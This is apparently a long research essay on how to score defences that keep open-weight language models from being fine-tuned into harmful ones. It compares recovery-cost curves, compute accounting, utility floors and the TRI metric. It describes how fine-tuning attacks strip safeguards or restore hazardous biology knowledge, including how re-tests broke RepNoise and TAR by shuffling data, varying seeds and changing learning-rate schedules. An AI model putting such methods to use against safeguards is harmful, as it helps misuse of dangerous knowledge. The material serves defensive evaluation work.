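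Nothing enforces these protections after release. With enough training, an attacker moves the weights outside the region the defence covered, or trains for longer than the developer simulated.

The experiment fits this account but does not isolate the mechanism, since Zloczower and colleagues do not report how far the weights had moved when each defence failed. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives more direct evidence by varying the length of the simulated attack. The defence was weak when trained against 50 simulated steps and improved quickly as the number rose to 300, after which the gains shrank. The gains may have shrunk because the attacker's data differ from the defender's, so a longer simulation drifts further from the real attack.

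A defender can therefore gain more resistance by simulating longer attacks, but each increase in length adds less resistance, and the simulation takes a lot of computation. Henderson and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds of 16 simulated steps, or 800,000 steps in total, for a defence that they tested against attacks of at most 1,000 steps. An attacker can respond to a longer simulation by training for longer.

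### Cost at the attacker's best setting

Zloczower and colleagues plotted hazard at every budget. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues instead fixed a recovery threshold and counted the fine-tuning steps needed to reach it. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60% or the run reached 510 steps, with three runs at each of five learning rates.

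| Defence | Accuracy before the attack | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the attacker's best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | more than 510 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | more than 510 | 66 |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest learning rate would report censored costs for RMU and TAR, and might conclude that both had held. An attacker can pick the learning rate, so the last column is the one that counts. (A model by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers filtered hazardous documents out of its training data, needed 126 steps, but it is not a version of Llama.)

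The last column also shows why supporters like this method. Every model fails within 100 steps, so a pass-or-fail test at 500 steps would treat them all alike, but the attacker needed roughly three times as many steps against TAR as against RMU. The step counts need some caution, because the undefended model started closer to 60% than the others, and the results suggest that Rosati and colleagues checked accuracy only every ten steps. Also, 66 steps is still very few.

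### What to put on the horizontal axis

Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators have no standard measure of an attacker's costs and count them in tokens, steps, compute or effort. This can make results look contradictory. They write that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by other researchers find that the best defences withstand several hundred steps. These figures need not conflict, since 300 steps with 32 examples per step use up to 9,600 examples.

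Floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs, allow a fairer comparison. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, running a model with $N$ weights over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice that. Training for $S$ steps with $B$ examples per step therefore takes about

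$$F \approx 6\,N L B S.$$

The table below applies this formula to three attacks of exactly 1,000 steps. It assumes a rented GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second and costs $2 an hour.

| Weights | Examples per step | Tokens per example | Total tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | 512 | 4.1 million | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.5 | $1 |
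| 8 billion | 64 | 2,048 | 131 million | $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 17 | $35 |
| 70 billion | 64 | 2,048 | 131 million | $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 153 | $306 |

The most expensive attack takes 280 times as much compute as the cheapest, for the same number of steps. (LoRA skips up to a third of the operations, because it does not compute updates for the frozen weights.)

The ranking of published attacks by size also depends on the unit of measurement. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues ran for 3,375 steps, while the longest attacks in TamperBench ran for 1,024. But the Zloczower attack used 8 examples of at most 512 tokens per step, or up to 13.8 million tokens in total, while a TamperBench attack may use up to 34 million. The Zloczower attack used more distinct examples, with 9,000 against 1,350 for TamperBench.

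Steps are the easiest unit to record and are adequate for comparing a defended model with its parent under an identical attack. Token counts account for the number and length of examples but not for the size of the model. They also depend on each model's tokenizer and on whether evaluators include the prompts. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the harmful answers, include repeats, and warn that the total does not measure compute.

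The number of distinct examples an attack needs instead measures how hard the data is to obtain. Data for removing refusals is very easy to obtain. Training on the ten examples that were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Data for restoring expert knowledge may be scarcer, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding it is a real obstacle. The curves by Zloczower and colleagues provide little evidence on this, because the attack had used every example once by step 1,125 and only repeated them afterwards.

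Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer floating-point operations because the count does not depend on the hardware, and an evaluator can convert it into energy, time or money. However, the count leaves out memory, which often determines whether someone can run an attack. Money is the unit an attacker cares about, but a curve in dollars goes out of date as prices change. The best compromise is probably to report the number of operations and distinct examples, with enough detail about the attack for others to work out the other measures.

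None of these units measures skill, and most evaluators leave out failed attempts. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of training settings tried as one possible measure of the compute used. If an attacker needed all 40 trials of a TamperBench search to find settings that work, the attack would take about 40 times as much compute as the successful run alone.

### What a delay is worth

A delay helps only if the attacker is short of resources or time. At the prices assumed above, a full run of the attack by Zloczower and colleagues would cost less than $4 and take under two hours. At the highest learning rate, every defended version of Llama-3.1 was about as harmful as its parent by the end of the run. Better defences may not add much to the time or cost. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

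A recovery cost of a few dollars seems unlikely to deter anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Those users are unlikely to start a training run at any price, and the malicious actors will readily pay a few dollars.

Supporters can reply that the low recovery costs are a finding, and that evaluators needed the curves to discover it. A defence that withstood a month of training on a large cluster would be more useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for building resilience to the risks of open models. Open models are only months behind proprietary ones, so an extra month could be a meaningful part of the time available to build that resilience, for instance by fixing software flaws that a new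 model can find. No defence described so far comes close to providing such a delay.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish protection against motivated attackers from protection against accidents, where even a modest delay may be enough. For example, a business that fine-tunes a model for 300 steps may stop before the model's safeguards fail. Measuring protection against accidents would require curves for harmless training data, but Zloczower and colleagues trained only on harmful data.

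Rosati and colleagues proved a limit on defences that work by slowing training down. An attacker who understands such a defence can restore the normal speed by making the model larger. The compute needed rises in proportion to the enlargement, which grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. Raising the strength setting from a thousand to a million doubles the enlargement needed.

### The cost of measuring cost

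A curve takes many more evaluations than a single score. Zloczower and colleagues ran 96 attacks, including some on four additional undefended models, and evaluated 2,016 checkpoints. They had to generate and judge about two million responses and ask 1.2 million test questions. Scoring only the final models would have taken one twenty-first of this work.

Even so, they took the results for all 21 budgets from a single long run, so warmup distorts the early checkpoints. A stricter evaluator would run a separate attack for each budget and search for the best settings each time. With a search as thorough as TamperBench's, 21 budgets would take 6,720 fine-tuning runs per model.

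The extra training is less of a burden than one might expect from those numbers, because most of the runs are short. Separate runs at all 21 budgets that Zloczower and colleagues used would total 10,516 steps, about three times the longest run. If each budget is double the one before, all the shorter runs together take fewer steps than the longest. Scoring the models is then the larger burden. An evaluator who cares about only one threshold can reduce it by bisection, testing the middle checkpoint first and then repeating the process on the half that must contain the crossing. This finds the crossing among 21 checkpoints in about five evaluations if hazard rises steadily, but it doesn't always. With VAA on Qwen3, hazard peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, so bisection could miss a crossing of a 0.3 threshold.

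### When one attacker pays for everyone

The cost to recover is the price of the first successful attack. Whoever pays it can upload the tampered weights, and others can then download them without paying for another attack. If 1,000 people download the result of the $306 attack in the table above, the attack has cost about 31 cents per person. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes numerous such models. Hosting platforms can delete these models, but Casper and colleagues say the platforms struggle to identify them reliably, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

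This objection applies equally to the worst-case score, since a defence that fails for one attacker within the budget fails for everyone once that attacker shares the model. It is stronger for some safeguards than others. A model that no longer refuses requests has many harmless uses, and people share such models openly. Someone who has restored a model's knowledge of biological weapons has good reasons to keep quiet about it. Each group that wanted the same ability might then have to do the full recovery itself, although there is little evidence about how such groups behave.

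Where sharing is likely, breaking a defence has to cost more than the richest person or group willing to share the result would spend, so what a typical attacker can afford is irrelevant. A developer can read $C(h)$ off the curve, but still has to guess how much that person or group would spend. The curve lets the developer make this guess after the measurements are in and revise it without rerunning the attacks.

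## How benign utility must enter the score

A developer who wanted only tamper resistance could overwrite a model's weights with random noise. Tamirisa and colleagues point this out in the paper that introduced TAR, and it applies to both ways of scoring defences. The noise model is useless, but its hazard scores are as low as possible, and no attack within a realistic budget raises them. Its cost to recover equals the cost of training a model from scratch, which is the ideal that Henderson and colleagues set for a defence.

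Nobody proposes making a model output noise as a defence, but some published defences reduce benign utility a good part of the way to that point, and this loss can't be detected from their hazard scores alone.

### Ability before and after the attack

Higher released utility is better for the developer and for everyone who uses the model honestly. The developer wants post-attack utility to be low, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason gives the attacker little. An evaluator who combines the two into one number therefore has to count released utility in the defence's favour and post-attack utility against it.

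An attack can raise or lower a model's ability. Zloczower and colleagues measured ability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, most of them with four options, so guessing gives a little over 0.25. When they attacked Llama-2 with the defence Vaccine at their highest learning rate, hazard rose and ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker ended up with a more capable model than the developer would have published. The same attack on Qwen3 with the defence VAA cut ability from 0.455 to 0.255, no better than guessing, and hazard ended at 0.241. Hazard scores alone would correctly rank the attacked Llama-2 as the more dangerous model, but they would not show how large the difference is.

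### What defences cost before any attack

TAR is the best-documented case of damage at release. Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that Tamirisa and colleagues published, and the model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for its undefended parent. Some of the loss comes from the answer format. The TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its responses, often writing out the text of an option instead, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. Regrading with a language model raised the score by 6 points, to 0.24, though Hossain and colleagues elsewhere attribute 8 points of the drop to format. With either figure, about 20 points of the 27-point drop come from wrong answers.

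Guessing scores about 11% on MMLU-Pro, so the parent model's margin over guessing is 34 points. The TAR model keeps 7 of those points, or 13 after regrading. On the easier MMLU, Tamirisa and colleagues reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7%, which leaves 70% of the margin. A developer who checked only MMLU would greatly underestimate how much benign utility the defence removes.

TAR was also the published defence that lowered the worst-case score most, by 0.12 in the KDD version of TamperBench. Its loss of ability does not explain the whole reduction. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, against 10% for its parent, and lost ability alone would not make a model refuse more often. But no defended model in the benchmark combined TAR's resistance with its parent's ability. CRL, which Hossain and colleagues had earlier called Triplet, kept an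 MMLU-Pro score of about 0.45, but its average score after malicious tampering was 0.85, the same as its parent's.

Two other defences did worse than TAR. CTRL rewrites training data to hinder later harmful fine-tuning, and T-Vaccine trains refusals while perturbing selected layers of the model. Hossain and colleagues applied both to two Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights, and MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is worse than guessing. The CTRL model kept repeating the answer to one of the prompt's worked examples, and the T-Vaccine model copied examples or stopped before answering. Removing the examples from the prompt did not help.

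It is unclear whether CTRL's rewriting caused its low accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data without the rewriting, accuracy was also very low, at 0.03 on questions without worked examples. They had cut the training from the original paper's 50 passes to 5, because 50 made the model forget too much, and they suggest that the settings or data may need further adjustment. A test of released utility therefore measures a particular implementation. The result should still count, because developers publish implementations, but it is weak evidence against the underlying idea.

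The evaluator's choice of test matters here too. On the helpfulness measure that CTRL's developers use, the defended version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about as helpful as before, although its MMLU-Pro score had collapsed. The damage may have been mostly to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. After tampering, the CTRL models had malicious averages of at least 0.70, and StrongREJECT gives such scores only to answers that its judge finds fairly specific and convincing. A model broken in every respect would be unlikely to score that high unless the attacker's fine-tuning had repaired it.

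VAA kept hazard low on Zephyr throughout the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, but the defended model had lost more than half of undefended Zephyr's margin over guessing before the attacks began. Its ability started at 0.425, against 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues chose VAA's settings with an objective that combined hazard and ability, which allows a large drop in hazard to offset a large loss of ability.

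Low ability probably doesn't fully explain VAA's success, though. The Llama-2 model with Vaccine started at a similar level, 0.451, and the attack still brought its hazard to 0.393. The comparison is loose because the two models have different parents, but it suggests that a model with this much ability can usually learn to comply. VAA may have produced real resistance, but with a loss of ability that few developers would accept.

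### A harmful model that cannot do much

After an attack, an evaluator can make the opposite error and count a ruined model as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful result of full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, an undefended model, without limiting how much ability it could lose. The selected model's MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, but the judge still rated it very harmful. A harm classifier, which is cruder than the judge, can make a worse error by flagging as harmful the disfluent text of a model whose training has diverged, meaning that the updates grew so large that they wrecked the weights.

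A utility floor removes these cases, but its level is a matter of judgement and affects the results. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of ability instead of 10%, hazard scores rose further, sharply so for two of the Qwen3 models. Across 48 pairs of models and attacks, changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT had a correlation of −0.39, so the attacks that raised hazard most tended to damage ability more. A strict floor will therefore exclude some of the most harmful models, and Hossain and colleagues sensibly publish results for a 10% limit, a 20% limit and no limit.

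How capable a tampered model must be to help an attacker depends on the misuse. A model that has lost most of its physics knowledge can still be useful for writing phishing emails. For hazards in biology, a general test may not measure the right ability. In the TamperBench data, when MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by a similar amount in 79% to 89% of cases, which supports using MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for all of them. But MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with scores on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills. A floor on MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor guide to whether a tampered model could still help in a laboratory.

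### What the floor refers to

A floor also needs a reference point. If $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference ability and $\delta$ the share of it that an attack may destroy, the worst-case score becomes

$$W_\delta(b) = \max_{a \in A} \{\, H(a,b) : U(a,b) \ge (1-\delta)\,U_{\text{ref}} \,\}.$$

With TAR's numbers and $\delta = 0.1$, the choice of reference decides the result. If the reference is the defended model as released, at 0.18, the floor is 0.162. Every attack that leaves the model at 0.162 or above counts, so the evaluator scores attacks on a model that was already broken. If the reference is the undefended parent, at 0.45, the floor is 0.405, and an attack counts only if it more than doubles the TAR model's utility. Quite possibly no attack does, which would leave the set of attacks in the formula empty. An evaluator who treats an empty set as "no successful attack" would then give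 the broken model a perfect score. The noise model gets a perfect score in the same way.

(An empty set is likely but not certain, because fine-tuning can restore lost ability, as it did for Llama-2 with Vaccine. An attacker could also mix ordinary text into the training data for this purpose.)

TamperBench appears to measure its utility limit against the defended model. Hossain and colleagues describe the limit as relative to "the unattacked model", and their results fit that reading. The TAR model has a worst-case score of about 0.76 under the 10% rule, and the CTRL and T-Vaccine models have malicious averages of at least 0.70. Those scores would be very unlikely if every counted attack had to reach 90% of the parent model's ability.

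With this choice, the floor excludes almost nothing for the weakest models. CTRL's accuracy is 0.08, so its floor is 0.072, which is below the 0.11 that random guessing gives. CTRL's malicious average therefore does not establish that the attacker got a capable model. A 10% loss of raw accuracy also takes a larger share of a weaker model's margin over guessing. At the floor, the undefended parent would keep 87% of its margin, while the TAR model would keep only 74%. Setting the floor on the margin over guessing instead of raw accuracy would correct this.

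Readers can't tell from either reference whether the defence has ruined the product. The defended model's utility at release needs its own test, which a defence should pass before anyone looks at its hazard score. Suppose a developer requires the defended model to keep 95% of its parent's accuracy, or at least 0.4275 in this example. A floor that allows a 10% drop is then at least 0.385 if the reference is the defended model, and 0.405 if it is the parent, so the choice of reference matters much less. TAR, CTRL and T-Vaccine would all fail the release test on the Llama 3 models before any attack.

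### Safety multiplied by capability

Another approach builds utility into the score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tune each model on hazardous biology for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. Safety at step $t$ is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). They multiply the two and add up the result over the whole attack, which gives the tamper resistance integral:

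$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^{T} \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt, \qquad T = 500.$$

As written, the integral could reach several hundred. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be per-step averages, calculated by dividing the integral by 500.

A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally hazardous. Scoring every step captures this difference, while testing only the final model misses it. Multiplying safety by capability at each step, instead of multiplying their averages at the end, also prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one step and capable at another. The noise model cannot score well because its capability is no better than guessing.

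Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models, averaging over four attacks that differ in their training data.

| Model | Defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | none | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
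| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Only three of these models have a defence against tampering or misuse. LAT trains a model while perturbing its internal activations, and RR disrupts its representations of harmful content. TAR comes last, which is the correct verdict on a badly damaged model. (The paper's text gives TAR's score as 0.161.)

The scale is less convincing than that verdict. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, so its score is their product, about 0.19. This is higher than TAR's score and nearly equal to Llama 3.2 1B's. If a model has the same accuracy $p$ on hazardous and harmless questions, its score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.19 for a guesser, peaks at 0.25 when the model gets half the questions right, and falls to 0.19 at 75% and 0.09 at 90%. So a better model with no defence can score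 worse than a guesser because it knows more biology along with everything else.

A score above 0.25 requires the model to be more accurate on the harmless questions than on the hazardous ones at some point in the attack. A defence can create that gap, but so can an easy choice of harmless questions or a training set that happened to contain little biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may rank at the top because of the synthetic text in its training data. If so, its score mixes the effect of what the model never learned with the effect of any safeguard. Attacking the undefended parent model in the same way and reporting the difference would separate the two effects.

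Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking does not include Llama 3 8B Instruct, the parent of all three defended models. Its baseline is a later model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the LAT model beats by 0.005. When they changed the number of examples per training step from 8 to 4, the baseline's score fell by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292. Third and sixth place differ by only 0.024, about as much as that change, so the ranking cannot show whether LAT or RR helped. Dahlgren and Muhamed take the 0.022 change as a sign of stability because scores across all eleven models differ by up to 0.21, and the top models did stay ahead under all four attacks.

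Unreadable answers probably distort TAR's score. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the attack, so it answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, and its capability averaged 0.144. Both accuracies are well below the 25% that guessing gives. A model can consistently score that low only if it avoids the right answers or gives answers that the marking software can't read. Unreadable answers are the likelier cause, given the missing letters that Hossain and colleagues found. A model that guesses, and whose answers are readable a third of the time, gets about 8% right. If so, the software counted the same failure as safety on one test and as incapacity on the other.

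Evaluators can avoid this marking problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters, as Zloczower and colleagues do, or by having a language model read the answers, as Hossain and colleagues did for TAR. In either case, evaluators should check the marking before they report far-below-chance accuracy on hazardous questions as evidence of safety.

The most serious objection is that the integral counts post-attack utility, so a model scores higher if it stays capable while someone trains it on hazardous material. Capability should count at step 0, when the model is released, but during an attack it benefits the attacker. Suppose two defended models start with a capability of 0.70 and a hazardous accuracy of 0.25, so both score 0.525 before the attack. Under attack, one keeps its capability while its hazardous accuracy rises to 0.60, so its score at that point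 is 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.28. The other collapses to guessing on everything and scores 0.19. The first model scores higher even though it gave the attacker a competent source of hazardous knowledge.

An average over 500 training steps has the same weakness as an average over attacks. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability often fall and then partly recover during training, so an attacker who saves the model regularly can keep whichever copy best combines low safety with high capability.

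### Comparing defences at equal ability

Multiplying safety by capability fixes an exchange rate between them. Dahlgren and Muhamed mention a weighted version, $\text{Safety}^p \cdot \text{Capability}^q$, but an evaluator would have to justify the weights, and developers will disagree about them. Plotting released utility against the worst-case score leaves the choice to the reader. A defence is ruled out only if another is better on both, and the remaining defences form a frontier.

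Dahlgren and Muhamed include such a plot, and the three defences occupy clearly different regions of it, but its capability axis averages over the attack and so has the problem described above. It is also easy to be on the frontier. The undefended parent usually has the highest ability and the noise model the lowest hazard, so both would usually stay on it. VAA on Zephyr would be on the frontier in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments because nothing else came near its hazard score, but the developer would still have to decide whether the resistance is worth losing 0.24 of ability.

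Matching released utility gives a cleaner comparison. The evaluator adjusts the strength of each defence until all the defended models have about the same ability before comparing hazard scores or recovery costs. Any remaining difference in hazard can't be the result of one defence doing more damage to the model's ability.

The results of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show why this matters. Xiao and colleagues observe that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which a model's internal representations vary most, and that further training quickly reverses those changes. Their unlearning method, MCU, targets the other directions instead. They combine it with two existing unlearning methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, and with CIR, which filters each update so that it disturbs general knowledge less. Their attack fine-tunes the unlearned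 model on 80% of the removed material and tests it on the rest.

The table gives some of their results for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. The WikiText column shows the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Method | MMLU before the attack | WikiText | Hazardous accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (not attacked) | 65.1% | 1.000 | 57.6% |
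| RMU | 52.8% | 1.207 | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 1.202 | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 1.006 | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 1.006 | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 1.001 | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 1.001 | 31.6% |

The last two rows are a good matched comparison. Their MMLU scores differ by 0.3 points and their WikiText errors are the same, yet adding MCU lowers hazardous accuracy after the attack by 5.6 points. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowers hazardous accuracy by 0.7 points and MMLU by another 3.5 points, so the small gain in resistance may come from the extra damage. Plain RMU has almost the same WikiText error with and without MCU, so an evaluator who matched those two models on WikiText alone would think they were equally capable.

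Even when defences are matched on ability, developers may have put more effort into tuning some than others. In a test on biology questions, Xiao and colleagues tried five values of the setting that controls how many directions MCU leaves alone. MMLU stayed between 64.5% and 64.7%, but accuracy after the attack ranged from 24.2% to 36.7%, compared with 29.7% for the same method without MCU. A poor choice of setting made the model less resistant than leaving MCU out, with no visible loss of ability. A fair comparison would give every defence the same number of tuning attempts and choose settings using a different attack from the one used for the final score.

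Matching therefore takes a lot of compute, since every candidate strength needs its own attacks. Hossain and colleagues did something similar when they ran 30 trials per defence to find the settings that best resisted a weakened attack. They selected only for low hazard, but in five of six cases the chosen settings still reduced ability less than the defaults did. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro by 8 points instead of 14. Default settings are evidently a poor guide to how much ability a defence removes. But 8 points is still a large loss, and selecting for ability as well might have reduced it further. Some defences may have no setting that preserves enough ability, so they fail the release test and there is nothing to match.

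Matching takes a lot of resources, so it suits a study of a few promising defences better than a public benchmark. A benchmark can use a release test followed by a floor, which takes far fewer resources, and should also report the full hazard and ability scores so that readers can draw their own frontier.

### Crediting a defence that ruins the attacker's model

The rules matter most for self-destructing defences. Zloczower and colleagues survey 15 defences, three of which are of this kind: SDD, CTRAP and SEAM. CTRAP trains the model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning should make it output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. SEAM shapes the model so that updates that improve its harmful answers worsen its ordinary ones.

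If such a defence works, the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is too weak to be useful. Neither a hazard score without a floor nor a plain cost-to-recover curve would credit the defence, because the model does comply. The integral would penalise it for the lost capability. A floor scores it correctly, provided that the model performed well before the attack, because attacks that trigger the collapse no longer count.

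Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on how much ability loss the score allows and which model it uses as the reference. On Zephyr with CTRAP, the attack with the highest learning rate raised hazard from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered ability from 0.574 to 0.501, a 12.7% loss. If the score allowed a 10% loss, it would exclude the final model and the defence would seem to have worked. If it allowed 20%, the attack would count as successful. With undefended Zephyr's 0.664 as the reference and a 10% allowance, the floor would be 0.598, and the CTRAP model would be below it before the attack began.

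The attack did not ruin the model, whose ability of 0.501 was still about twice what guessing gives. More than half of the total loss, from 0.664 to 0.501, was already present at release, so honest users bear it too. Self-destruction accounts for at most the remaining 0.073, and perhaps less, because harsh fine-tuning also damages undefended models, as Qwen3-8B showed. A fair evaluator would credit a self-destructing defence only with the damage beyond what the same attack does to its parent model.

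The cost-to-recover method can do this by requiring hazard and ability together. If $u$ is the ability that an attacker needs, the joint cost is

$$C(h, u) = \min \{\, b : H(a,b) \ge h \ \text{and}\ U(a,b) \ge u \ \text{for some}\ a \in A \,\}.$$

For a defence that really destroys the model, $C(h)$ may be a few dozen steps while $C(h, u)$ exceeds the largest budget tried. The gap is the protection that self-destruction adds. The same saved copy of the model must meet both the hazard and utility conditions. An attacker can stop before the model collapses, so an evaluator has to measure ability throughout the attack, as Zloczower and colleagues did, not only at the end.

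A natural choice for $u$ is the ability of the best open model with weaker safeguards, because an attacker whose tampered model falls below that would do better to switch to it. This floor doesn't depend on how badly the defence damaged the model. It rises as better open models appear, so any fixed value goes out of date. It also treats all misuse alike, though a specialised attacker might accept a weak general model that knows one subject well.

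Attackers can also look for settings that avoid the collapse. When Hossain and colleagues repeated tests from the SDD paper, the defence held against fine-tuning on 10 examples, and attacks with 50 or 100 examples reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy as intended. But under the full TamperBench search, the malicious average with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and every attack included in those averages kept at least 90% of the released model's accuracy.

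### Ease of harmless fine-tuning

People download open weights largely to adapt them, so the ability to learn new tasks is part of what a developer releases. MMLU-Pro doesn't measure this ability. A defence could leave a model's test scores unchanged but make the model nearly impossible to train, which would remove much of the reason for using open weights.

T-Vaccine shows that a defended model can perform poorly before fine-tuning but well after it. Its developers designed it for fine-tuning services and measured benign ability after a customer had fine-tuned the model. Hossain and colleagues repeated one of those tests on Llama-2-7B. After fine-tuning on data of which 10% was harmful, the model reached 91.2% accuracy on the customer's task and gave harmful answers 7% of the time. The T-Vaccine models that scored 0.07 to 0.09 on MMLU-Pro were Llama 3 models that had not been fine-tuned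 after the defence was applied. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the defence may never have been meant to perform well before fine-tuning. A customer who always fine-tunes could accept that, but most people who download open weights expect a model that works straight away.

TamperBench includes harmless fine-tuning as a source of accidental harm. Its evaluators measure hazard and general ability afterwards, but not whether the model learned anything from the new data. To test how easily the defended model learns, evaluators could train it and its parent on the same harmless task and compare how much training each needs to reach the same performance.

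That comparison would also put recovery costs in perspective. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, an attacker needed 66 steps to recover hazardous knowledge from the TAR model and 10 from its undefended parent, or 6.6 times as many. If harmless tasks also took 6.6 times as many steps, TAR would have made the model harder to train in general without making it safer in particular. A useful defence slows harmful training much more than harmless training, and the ratio of the two slowdowns measures how selective it is. If $B(q)$ is the budget needed to reach performance $q$ on a harmless task, the ratio is

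$$\frac{C_{\text{defended}}(h) \,/\, C_{\text{parent}}(h)}{B_{\text{defended}}(q) \,/\, B_{\text{parent}}(q)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the defence cannot tell an attacker from a customer.

The benign utility score will depend on which harmless tasks evaluators choose. A defence that lets a model learn to write advertisements might still block a hospital from training it on virology or a security firm from training it on malware reports, since their data resemble an attacker's. Self-destructing defences carry a greater risk, because harmless training that triggers them breaks the model. Evaluators should therefore include tasks close to the hazard as well as distant ones. In these harmless runs, unlike in an attack, a defence should get credit if the model stays capable throughout training, so a score like the one in TamperTest would be suitable.

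## Whether the attacks are strong enough for either score to hold

Utility rules decide which attacks count, but evaluators can only count attacks that someone has run. If $W^*(b)$ and $C^*(h)$ are the worst-case score and the cost to recover over every attack that anyone could mount, not only those in the ensemble, then the measured worst-case score is a lower bound and the measured cost an upper bound, apart from measurement noise:

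$$W(b) \le W^*(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(h) \ge C^*(h).$$

A better attack can overturn a finding that a defence held, but no later attack can reverse a finding that it failed. The accuracy of the scores depends on how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence, and the first people to attack a new defence are usually the ones who built it.

### Two defences tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise and TAR using the developers' released weights. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind the developers claimed their safeguards could withstand.

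RepNoise's developers reported that their version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. The originally reported scores fell within the range of the new runs, so they were valid but showed only one of several possible outcomes.

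The same thing happened with TAR, whose undefended parent scores about 71% on WMDP's biology questions. In the original evaluation, two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated failed completely and a third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of all three attacks exceeded 60%. They also found that the released code could cancel the shuffling or override the chosen seed, so an evaluator who ran it with several seeds might have repeated the same run.

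One failed run is weak evidence that a model resists an attack. If an attack works 40% of the time, a single attempt fails 60% of the time, but five independent attempts all fail only about 8% of the time. An attacker can keep trying new seeds, and the developer can't control which ones.

Qi and colleagues then replaced the original training code with a standard trainer from Hugging Face, a machine-learning software company. The attacks on both defences became more reliable, and RepNoise ended up as vulnerable as the model it was built from. The original RepNoise code may have weakened the attack by mistakenly training the model to predict the prompt and the blank padding as well as the harmful answer. In addition, 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with separate data and again found no significant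 difference between the defended and undefended models.

For TAR, changing the learning-rate schedule was enough to make the attack succeed consistently, whereas the original version sometimes failed. The defence seems to make the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, with updates so large that they damage the model. Raising the learning rate more slowly and then letting it decay avoids most of this instability. The new attack took an estimated $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, the same as the old one, which costs about $5 at the GPU price assumed earlier.

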